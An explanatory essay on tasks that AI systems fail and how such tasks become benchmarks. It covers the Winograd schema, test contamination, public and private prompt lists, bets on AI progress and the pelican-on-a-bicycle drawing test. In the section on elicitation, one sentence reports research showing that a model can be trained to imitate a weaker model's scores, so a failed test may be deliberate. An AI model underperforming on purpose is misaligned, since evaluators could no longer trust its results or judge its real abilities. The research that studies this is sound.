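# Tasks that AI systems fail, as early warnings and as future benchmarks

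## What a failed task can tell us, and what a later pass can

People who track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often collect *failure tasks*, which are tasks chosen because current AI systems fail them. A failure task may be a trick question, a request for a drawing, a programming job or an unsolved problem in mathematics. The collector tries it again whenever a developer releases a new system. The first pass may be an *early warning*, a sign of an arriving ability that comes while there is still time to act on it.

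Many failure tasks become benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. To make one, someone has to write more tasks of the same kind and determine the right answers. Usually people have to take the test too, because a system's score of 70 percent is hard to interpret without a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Developers then report their systems' scores, which rise over time. Eventually the test reaches *saturation*, the point at which the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them, and collectors look for harder tasks.

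Few of these tasks matter much in themselves. They are useful for what they suggest about a system's other abilities, but that is hard to judge. Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez point out in *Tracking AI* that after a system solves a task, researchers struggle to tell whether it would still succeed with different data, subject matter or computing power. Researchers infer from a failure that a system lacks an ability, and from a pass that it has one. Each inference holds only under a condition that is easy to forget. Both inferences caused problems with the Winograd schema, a test proposed in 2010 and examined in a post-mortem in 2022.

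### The Winograd schema

Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis on computers and language contained this sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators. Grammar and word order cannot explain the switch, because they are the same in both versions. A reader seems to need some knowledge of the world, namely that a council afraid of violence has a reason to refuse a permit, and that a group calling for violence gives the council a reason to refuse.

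Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed making a test out of such pairs in 2010. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, set out the proposal more fully two years later. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. These are *paired items*, meaning two versions of a task that differ in one fact, so that the right answer changes. Any trick that ignores the changed wording gives the same answer to both sentences, and so gets exactly one of them right. Because the examiner shows only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, the trick does no better than chance.

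Levesque and colleagues also rejected pairs that word association could settle. A sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus "because it was going so fast" is a bad item because "racecar" and "fast" already appear together in text. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck makes the item better. They wanted the test to be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge body of English text would not help much, and added in brackets that this assumed nobody had posted the answers on the Web.

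"The Winograd Schema Challenge" argued that a program that failed would have serious gaps in its understanding, obvious even to a non-expert, and that a program that passed would be "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". It predicted that success would require knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life, and expressed the hope that the challenge would push researchers to find ways of representing that knowledge. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that the contest would lead to clever techniques for beating it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

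AI systems continued to fail the Winograd Schema Challenge for some years. It ran as a competition once, in 2016, at a large AI conference, with a prize of $25,000. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six systems. The first round had 60 pronoun problems, most of them taken from published fiction and non-fiction and without a twin sentence. The best systems got 58 percent, and a team needed 90 percent to have a chance at the prize. No team qualified for the second round, so the organisers never tested any system on the real schemas. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) gave a larger pool of problems and schemas to 21 people, whose answers matched the intended ones 91 percent of the time.

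*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), reports that the best result on the standard set of 273 sentences rose from 72.5 percent in May 2019 to 90.1 percent that November. The improvement came from language models, which are neural networks trained to predict words in very large amounts of text. These models had then been trained further on pronoun problems.

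Much of that further training used *WinoGrande*, a dataset meant to make the test harder. Davis could write about three schemas an hour, which is why the original set was so small. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write 77,000 sentences in pairs, and kept the 53,000 that other workers found clear. Many of these still contained giveaways that a human author would not notice. In one, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, and "he" is very weak. A system can pick William by matching the negative word "weak" to the negative half of the sentence.

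To remove such items, the team used a slightly softer version of *adversarial filtering*, which keeps only the items that chosen AI systems got wrong. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and 64 simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data, guessed the answer from the numbers alone. A sentence became a candidate for removal if at least three quarters of the guesses on it were right. The filter dropped up to 500 candidates in each round until too few candidates remained. About 12,000 sentences survived, and the team added the removed ones back as extra training material, for a total of about 44,000.

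On WinoGrande, the filtered test, the best model scored 79.1 percent, against 94 percent for people. But a model trained on WinoGrande's problems scored 90.1 percent on the easier original schemas. By 2021 a system had also come close to human performance on WinoGrande, scoring about 91 percent.

### What the authors made of it

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern from the original proposal, set out three aims for the challenge: to be easy for people and clearly a matter of common sense, to be easy to score, and to be an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. They conclude that it met the first two but not the third. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to do the same. The schemas also covered a narrow range of common sense. Only one, for instance, dealt with what people know about one another's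 beliefs.

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a model trained on WinoGrande and gave it a point only when it got both halves of a pair right. On the original schemas, its score fell from 89.7 to 79.4 percent. This is the largest drop its errors could cause, so in every pair it missed, it must have got one half right and the other wrong. A system that gives the same answer to both sentences, ignoring the changed word, produces this pattern. In a second check, they cut each sentence down to the part with the pronoun, which in Winograd's example would leave only "because they feared violence". The model got 65 percent, although no one should do better than chance without knowing who "they" might be.

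Guessing gets both halves right only a quarter of the time, so 79 percent is still well above chance. Elazar and colleagues found that models without the extra training scored at chance under their stricter rules, and concluded that the skill came mostly from that training. Yet GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI that was given at most a few dozen examples of the task, got 88.3 percent on the original sentences under ordinary scoring. Some of those sentences were in its training text, so that score is not fully reliable either. The 2022 verdict covers only what the test had established about the systems of its time, not what language models could ever do.

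As an early warning, the schema had a mixed record. Systems stayed near chance for most of a decade and then closed most of the gap within a year, which left anyone watching the score little time to react. The systems that closed it were large pretrained language models, which were much more general than pronoun solvers and were not the knowledge-based reasoners the authors had expected.

### When a failure sets an upper bound

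An *upper bound* is a level of ability that a system is shown not to exceed. A failed task establishes an upper bound at the time of the test only if the tester drew out the system's best performance. Trying to do so is called *elicitation*, and it can include trying different wordings, allowing several attempts, supplying tools or worked examples, and sometimes training the model a little on the form of the task.

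The Winograd record has two cases of failures that were partly caused by something other than the AI system's ability. In one, at the 2016 competition, unexpected punctuation in the input files caused problems for the systems entered by Quan Liu. After the files were corrected, one system's score rose from 45 to 58 percent. The fault lay in what would now count as the *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

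The other case came in 2018, when a collection of language tests called GLUE included Winograd sentences in a different form. It asked whether a second sentence, such as "The demonstrators feared violence", followed from the first, instead of asking what "they" referred to. Systems built on the language model BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. By June 2019 a system had reached 89 percent. Kocijan and colleagues note that the problems are much easier to approach when turned back into questions about pronouns. Better training also helped, but the form of the question caused some of the 2018 failure.

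Scoring can also go wrong. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found an error in a widely used program for testing language models. When they gave it the official solutions to a set of mathematics problems, it scored them at about 70 percent, so a model that solved every problem would have seemed to fail about three in ten.

Researchers now treat it as settled that failing a test does not prove a model lacks the capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that tests set only a lower bound on capability, and gives poor elicitation as the usual reason. It also cites work showing that developers can train a model to imitate the scores of a weaker one, so a failure may even be deliberate. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) likewise distinguishes failing a task from lacking the competence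 to do it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, says that a claim about what a model can do, without an account of how the testers elicited it, is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The audit cites findings by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that on some tasks the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version.

"From below only" is perhaps too strong a rule for everyday use. If several teams with a stake in succeeding try hard for a year and all fail, that is decent evidence of a real limit, though only for the system they had and the methods they knew. A casual failure is also useful, because it shows what an ordinary user can expect when typing an ordinary question.

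### When a pass shows ability

The opposite danger is *fitting*: training, deliberate or not, that raises a test score more than the ability the test is meant to measure. One cause is *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data. This can happen without bad intent, because developers train on text gathered from the Web, where people post tests. The Winograd challenge was planned to test programs on hidden schemas, but a collection of more than a hundred schemas was also published with the answers. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one large public collection of training text contains 58 percent of the original test items.

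An example with invented numbers can illustrate how much fitting weakens a pass. Suppose that, before testing a model, we give it a probability of 0.2 of having some general ability. If it has the ability, it passes the task with probability 0.95. If it lacks the ability, it passes an unpublished task with probability 0.05, by luck or by some shortcut, and a published task that it has trained on with probability 0.6.

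Now imagine 1,000 such models. Of these, 200 have the ability and 190 of them pass. Of the 800 that lack it, 40 pass the unpublished task. So 190 of the 230 passes are genuine, and a pass raises the probability of real ability from 0.2 to about 0.83. On the published task, 480 of the 800 get through. Only 190 of 670 passes are genuine, and the probability rises to about 0.28. In symbols, for the two tasks in turn:

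P(ability | pass) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

P(ability | pass) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28

The model could give the same answers in both cases. The difference comes entirely from how often a model without the ability would have given them.

Of the same 1,000 models, 10 able ones and 760 others fail the unpublished task, so a failure cuts the probability that a model has the ability from 0.2 to about 0.01. If the tester elicits badly and able models pass only 30 percent of the time, 140 of them fail along with the same 760 others, and a failure lowers the probability only to about 0.16. Fitting does much less harm here, because a model that fails even a task it has trained on has only about a 0.03 chance of having the ability.

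The result in the example depends mostly on the 0.6, and experiments suggest that the real figure varies enormously. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on text that included copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost nothing, because the models had memorised solutions and could not do the mathematics.

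In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) found a smaller but more persistent effect. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a fact that could not be worked out from the question. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the missing facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their scores on the same items. Exposure to the facts raised scores by 3 to 11 percentage points. Most of that gain remained when the tasks were reworded, presumably because the same facts still determined the right answers.

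That is awkward, because rewording is the usual way to look for contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied it to MMLU, a public multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Across six leading models, average accuracy on law and ethics questions fell by 20 percentage points when the questions were reworded to refer to their subject indirectly, and separate probes for memorised items flagged 72.5 percent of the sample. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence of contamination, but a drop alone would be weaker evidence. When Gevers and colleagues reworded WinoGrande, every model they tried did worse, and one fell from 78 to 70 percent, but they found that memorisation had little effect. Their rewording moved the blank to the end of the sentence, which changed how they computed the score and may account for some of the fall.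 A model can also be able to do a task in one form but not in another without ever having seen the answers.

### Comparable or hard to fit

The obvious defence is a *private set* of test items, which the organisers withhold from developers and the public. Another is to keep the task loose, with no fixed wording or list of right answers, so that developers have less to train towards. Both give up some advantages of a fixed public test. Anyone can run a fixed public test on two systems a year apart and compare the scores, and anyone can find the bad items and complain. Outsiders have to trust the organisers of a secret test on the quality of the questions and the marking, and two careful judges of a loose task may disagree about whether the system passed.

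Kocijan and colleagues faced this choice early on. In 2013 Charles Ortiz, later an organiser of the competition, and others suggested that systems should have to explain their answers. The challenge's designers decided against it because they saw no clear way to grade an explanation. They now think the decision may have hastened the test's defeat, but add that if they had required explanations, they would probably be writing about how hard those were to grade.

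Later failure tasks differ in how much of their content was made public. The car wash question was a single everyday question that anyone could retype and reword, while some ARC-AGI puzzles were published and others were held back. Davis wrote another 60 Winograd schemas in 2015 and, as of 2022, had never published them. That keeps them out of the training data, but outsiders can't check whether they are good schemas.

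## Lists of failed prompts, private and public

The simplest way to collect failure tasks is to write down each *prompt* (the text a user types to a model) that gets a bad answer and try it again on the next model. Some people keep these prompts private, and others publish them.

### Personal lists, and whether to share them

In *My benchmark for large language models*, Carlini (2024) made tests from nearly 100 of his own past requests to models. Most of the tests run code that the model writes. In one, the model has to write a program that draws an American flag. Carlini's software runs the program, asks a model that can read images which flag the picture shows, and checks the reply for "United States" or "USA".

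Carlini typed each question as he normally would, without trying to elicit the models' best performance, and he did not care whether a model had memorised the answer. As he says himself, his list therefore helps him choose a model but is weak evidence of what models can do. Some of the early failures were still informative. In February 2024 none of the models he tried could recognise uuencoding, an old way of writing files as plain characters. They were also very bad at writing programs in an assembly language he had just invented, but a few attempts worked, and he judged that models were only just becoming able to do this. Occasional passes like these give early warning of a new ability, and a list that recorded only failures would leave them out.

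Edward Yang (ezyang) built a similar list using Carlini's software. *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* explains that he adds a task only if one of the best current models has failed it. One task was to convert recordings of a terminal session into plain text, frame by frame. The model's program did not start new frames at the same moments as the existing tool, but the model succeeded once Yang explained how that tool grouped its frames. He kept the vaguer prompt as the test because he thought he should not have to explain the grouping. Failing this task therefore does not set an upper bound on what a model can do, since Yang had already seen one succeed with a more detailed prompt.

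Both men favour publishing. Carlini put his tests online, and Yang wants programmers to pool theirs so that developers learn what users need and the makers of small open models get better data. He doesn't mind if his tasks become saturated, because that would mean the models had become better at his work.

Other people think such prompts should stay private. In April 2025 *Ask HN* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, asked readers to share a prompt that stumps every model. One commenter, whose reply began "No, please don't," kept a few prompts private for judging new models, because public tests leak into training data or developers game them. Another compared the prompts to FizzBuzz, an easy programming exercise that employers used to weed out weak candidates until applicants learned to prepare for it.

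Some commenters mocked the secrecy, because unreported faults don't get fixed. Others doubted that any company would train on strangers' riddles, or thought people could always write new ones. One replied that writing them had become harder, because his old prompts had all stopped working. The best argument for sharing was that if developers can easily train against a prompt, it "probably doesn't exploit a generic bias", so hiding it protects little of value.

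Someone choosing between models needs private prompts that the developers have not seen, but someone who wants a fault repaired has to report it. A sensible compromise is to describe the type of fault publicly, with one or two examples, and keep the other examples private. This works only if the list's owner can describe the type, which is difficult for a one-off riddle.

The thread also showed how easily a list can mislead. One commenter had altered a well-known riddle in which a father dies in a crash and the surgeon says of the surviving son, "He's my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In the altered version, a man dies and his cousin survives, so the surgeon could be either of the cousin's parents. Models still answered that the surgeon had to be the mother. A reader who tried the prompt missed the change too, so he thought that answer was correct. Without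 a human baseline, it is hard to say how much of the failure is specific to machines.

Publishing a failure can also spread the wrong answer. Another commenter recalled a blogger who had posted ChatGPT's description of a book that does not exist. When people later asked ChatGPT for a book like that, it searched the Web, found the post and repeated the false description.

### What Marcus and Davis published

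The best-known public lists come from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd schemas. *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which Marcus published in The Gradient in early 2020, collected simple questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. When GPT-3 came out a few months later, a user of the forum LessWrong tried the same examples on it and reported in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* that it handled all of them well. The user's prompt presented the questions as part of a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers "clearly and correctly". Because the wording changed along with the model, some of the improvement may have come from better prompting.

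Marcus and Davis wrote a longer list for GPT-3. OpenAI did not give them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests in August 2020. He ran most of the roughly 80 distinct prompts at two settings, for a total of 157 tests. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold finds that a teaspoon of grape juice has got into the cranberry juice and drinks it anyway. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

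In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. But they had first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and had thrown out every prompt it answered sensibly, without keeping a record. They therefore called the totals "essentially meaningless" and warned researchers not to measure progress with the list.

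In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed and ran them on its current version, which got four right, one wrong and one doubtful. In *My Bet* he described a cycle in which critics find a trivial task that a model fails and say that it requires true intelligence, a bigger model passes it, and the critics find another. Davis and Marcus (2022) responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by running 80 examples from the 2020 list on the new version. It succeeded on 50 percent, compared with 45 percent in 2020, a difference well within chance for so few prompts. It also failed some prompts that GPT-3 had passed in 2020. Asked how many frogs are on a log when two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven, but the new version answered five.

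They pointed out that by testing only old failures, Alexander could have found improvement but not decline. The bias can be large. Suppose a model gets each of 100 prompts right half the time, at random. About 50 go on the list of failures, and about 25 of those pass when we run them again on the same model. The score seems to have risen from 0 to 50 percent, although the model has not changed. GPT-3 did vary, often passing a prompt at one setting and failing it at the other.

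*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. That looks like more than luck, but the problems had been public for some time, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether they were in the training data.

Some of the prompts were also poor tests. In *Humans vs Gary Marcus*, Surge AI, which sells human data labelling, gave several of them to people. On a prompt about the language that someone from Trenton speaks, a third of the people did not give the "obvious" answer.

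### The bet on five pictures

Alexander's 2022 bet with a commenter named Vitor was for $100 and had fixed prompts and a deadline. DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, was bad at *compositionality*, or combining the parts of a scene as the prompt describes. Asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, it drew spheres and cubes but mixed up their positions. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this within months. Vitor thought the fault came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that fixing it might take human-level AI.

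On 1 June 2025 they were to give five prompts to the best image generator they could access and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. Robots could stand in for people, because some generators refused to draw humans. If the two disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

| Scene to draw | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 (Surge's verdict) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge's verdict) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander's verdict) | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 |
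|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in the raven's mouth | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | no | no | no | no | yes |
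| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

These terms were strict about detail but lenient about reliability. A generator that got one picture in ten right would have had a 65 percent chance of passing any one prompt and about a 77 percent chance of winning the bet.

In September 2022, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, saying that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Readers protested, and Surge's labellers accepted only the cat. They thought the bell looked more like a globe and the robot didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim. Surge tested again in January 2024, and Chen complained in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that most of the basketballs were more orange than red. In *Checking in on Scott's composition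 image bet with Imagen 3*, another reader counted four passes for Imagen 3, while Alexander counted three.

On the agreed date, ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) reports that Gwern ruled in his favour, accepting one ball as red because the whole image had a yellow tint.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but called it stupid, because developers can add training data to fix any prompt they know about. He asked 4o to draw a stage with five characters, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. But Marcus also found that 4o correctly drew a scientist at a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee, a new scene similar to those in the five public prompts, so training on those prompts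 cannot fully explain its success.

It seems more likely that image generators could combine more and more parts but still failed beyond some limit. Alexander found such a limit when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. The limit has since risen. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 that shows a police car chasing a horse on an astronaut on a pelican on a bicycle.

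### The bet on ten tasks

Marcus made a much broader bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. A panel acceptable to both will decide. A separate system for each task would not count, and each task should take no more than roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

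Four of the tasks are things that ordinary adults do: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and picking up a new video game within hours. Two need an expert: writing legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten, so even if it does everything else, it must also produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize calibre, with little or no human involvement. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus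 an 83 percent chance of winning.

*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, September 2026) put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". Marcus is one of the bettors, and by December his count looked too low, at least for the proofs. An amendment to the bet requires AI to correctly convert all the proofs in a test set of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Systems that can do this can very probably convert existing proofs, although someone still has to run the 20-paper test.

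It is doubtful that such a proof would also count as a Nobel-calibre discovery. The judges would have to accept mathematics as science, and VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Marcus objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that OpenAI had not disclosed the failure rate or the training behind an earlier batch of results, so nobody could tell whether the ability extended beyond mathematics.

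The evidence on the other tasks is mixed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI now often completes very large programming jobs, but only where checking the result is easy and cheap. The bet requires AI to do so "reliably", which is a higher standard than "often". On learning new games, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that AI struggled to improve at a complex board game through experience.

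### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

A much smaller failure became famous in 2024. When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", leading models often answered two instead of three. The cause is the way models receive text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, chunks that are often several letters long, and replaces each chunk with a number from a fixed list. "Strawberry" might become three numbers, standing for "str", "aw" and "berry". The number for "berry" doesn't show that the chunk contains two r's, so a model can learn this only from training text that spells the word out or discusses its spelling. To answer at once, the model has to recall the spelling of every chunk and add up the r's without writing anything down. If it first writes the word one letter at a time, each letter becomes a separate token and the counting is much easier.

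Models may have learned to count letters, or they may have learned only this one answer. A commenter in *Ask HN* suspected that OpenAI was training on variants of the question. Gwern replied that the company must be using none, because a single example would have fixed the problem within weeks, yet models had kept failing the question for most of a year and a half. His claim is too confident, because small models in the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues gained nothing from ten copies of a test, although a one-word answer is surely easier to memorise than a page of mathematics.

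Similar words provide a better check than "strawberry" itself. That word had been famous for a year when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but users soon found that the new model counted three b's in "blueberry". The weakness had persisted despite the publicity. The failure is weak evidence about reasoning in general, though, because a model can miscount letters it never receives and still handle the word's meaning well.

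### Picking only failures

Critics object that people who compile such lists search for failures and leave out successes. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis calls the results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and says he left out about ten correct answers to one story. A list like this can show that a kind of error exists, but not how common it is.

Marcus replies in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that what matters is whether errors of the same general kind recur, whether or not the particular prompts still fail. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends the lists on similar grounds in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He treats them as tests of the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does. A few errors that people never make are good evidence against that hypothesis, however many other prompts the model passes, but they are much weaker evidence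 about how fast AI is improving.

The reply's categories are also too broad, since errors in "physical reasoning" will persist until a model makes no physical mistakes at all. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he also expected them to succeed, so finding the failures would not have settled his disagreement with Marcus.

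The effort needed to find a failure would be more informative. Marcus conceded in 2022 that it might take three paragraphs to make a later model fail, where one had been enough before, and in 2025 he needed less than an hour to find half a dozen failures in 4o. If critics routinely recorded the time they spent and their unsuccessful attempts to make a model fail, readers could see whether errors of a given kind were becoming rarer. Such records would also make it harder to keep changing the subject. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) accuses sceptics of doing this after each new feat, by naming something AI has not yet done and promising to reconsider when it does.

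### Lists in 2026

In a 2026 talk, Peter Gostev of Arena, a website where users compare models, described two ways of tracking failures more systematically. The first is a public list of about 155 questions that make no sense. One question is how much of the variation in how often a team releases software comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names. A model answers well if it rejects the question. Another model grades the answers, and Gostev reads some of them to check the grading. A Hacker News commenter had used the same idea in 2025, asking models about the "Marathon crater", which does not exist.

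In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) found that Anthropic's latest Claude models rejected the nonsense prompts most often, while the GPT and Gemini models he tested accepted them about half the time. Apart from Claude, newer models were not clearly better. Letting a model reason for longer sometimes made it worse. GPT-5.4 briefly questioned the premise, then spent many paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway. Gostev suspects that training rewards models heavily for solving tasks and too little for refusing bad ones. This is a useful failure task because progress on other tests did not reliably carry over to it.

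The second way, used by Arena, lets users type whatever they like instead of using a fixed list. They see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, or mark both as bad. In contests between the top 25 models, the share of "both bad" votes was 17 to 20 percent before reasoning models appeared and fell to about 9 percent in early 2026. For software questions from experts, it fell from 23.5 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

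These figures include the successes, so they avoid the main fault of a list of failures. Developers also cannot train on a question that nobody has asked yet. But the questions change from month to month, and users probably ask for harder things as models improve, so the rate may understate progress. A "both bad" vote doesn't always mean that the answers were wrong, since someone who asks for a joke may reject two that aren't funny.

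## The pelican on a bicycle

On 25 October 2024 Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, gave 16 of them the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He has repeated it with most major models since. The prompt became famous, unlike those that Hacker News commenters kept to themselves, and many readers suspect that AI laboratories train for it. One way to check is to test whether a model does worse on very similar tasks.

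SVG, short for Scalable Vector Graphics, is a file format that describes a picture in text. The file lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours, and a web browser draws the picture from the list. For example, `<circle cx="60" cy="150" r="40"/>` makes a circle with a radius of 40 units, centred 60 units from the left edge and 150 from the top. A language model that produces only text can write such a file, but normally without seeing the result, so it must work out in numbers where everything goes. Before one attempt in December 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 planned wheels with a radius of 40, wheel centres 180 apart and a seat 60 above the centre of the rear wheel.

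In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) said he chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no SVG files of pelicans on bicycles existed yet for models to have trained on. A model would therefore have to put the scene together from what it had learned about pelicans, bicycles and SVG. In a May 2026 talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, he added that pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw and that pelicans can't ride bicycles.

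Simon Willison's test has no scoring rule. He looks at the drawing, often just one for each model and setting, and describes what is right and wrong with it. That makes the test a failure task rather than a benchmark, although he and others call it a benchmark.

### How the drawings changed

The early drawings were bad. In one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bicycle was two circles joined by a triangle, and the pelican was a grey oval with a yellow, banana-shaped beak. GPT-5, released in August 2025, drew a bicycle with all the right parts and a pelican whose legs reached the pedals. Progress wasn't steady. GPT-5.1 left out the spokes at its default setting. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) says the bird Claude Opus 4.5 drew in November 2025 looked like a duck and its bicycle had a very strange frame.

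Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better in February 2026. Its pelican had a fish in the bicycle basket and a leg on each side of the frame. Two days earlier, Elon Musk had complained that an Opus pelican had both legs on the same side and that nothing connected the pedals to the rear wheel. In September, Willison found in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra reliably placed the legs correctly only at its highest *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Willison's posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle" include a November drawing by GPT-6.2 Astra with a good bicycle, a good pelican and the feet on the correct sides. GLM-5.4, a Chinese model released the same month, still drew a bicycle that didn't look as if it would steer.

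One bad drawing does not show the best a model can do, because the model may draw better with more reasoning effort. At high effort, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a plain pelican for about 4 cents. At extra-high effort, its drawing cost about 24 cents and was as good as one from a more expensive Gemini model. But at maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 used up 128,000 tokens on reasoning and never returned a picture.

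In November 2025 Willison described an experiment by Robert Glaser, who let models turn their SVG files into images, inspect the images and try again. Most models added details but kept the composition of their first attempt, so being unable to see their drawings was probably not the only reason for the early failures.

### When better pelicans stopped meaning better models

Willison meant the test as a joke about how hard it is to compare models. For about a year, however, the models that drew better pelicans also tended to be more useful in general, which surprised him.

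The connection between how well a model draws a pelican on a bicycle and how useful it is broke down in April 2026. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (Willison, 2026) compared a 21-gigabyte model from Alibaba with Anthropic's newest Claude release. The small model got the bicycle frame right and Claude got it wrong, but Willison very much doubted that the small model was more useful. By July, in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026), he considered the connection "mostly severed". GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but he did not think it was as good a model as Fable.

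He now tells readers not to compare models this way. He says the most important thing about current models is whether they can use tools reliably through a long session, which a single drawing doesn't show. He still finds the pelicans useful for comparing successive models from one family, or one model at different levels of effort.

### "They would get caught"

Training for the test would explain why the pelicans improved out of step with everything else. Willison (2025) had already responded to this accusation in November 2025, in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* He mainly argued that the laboratories would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would try it on other creatures and vehicles, and if those drawings were notably worse, it would be obvious that the laboratory had trained for the test.

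He also pointed out that even the best pelicans still looked awful, so any such training was going badly. Training on his published collection would be a mistake, because most of its pelicans are very odd. Since then, the programmer Steve Cosman has tried to make such training less effective by posting mislabelled pictures, including one of a bear on a snowboard titled "Pelican Riding a Bicycle #1".

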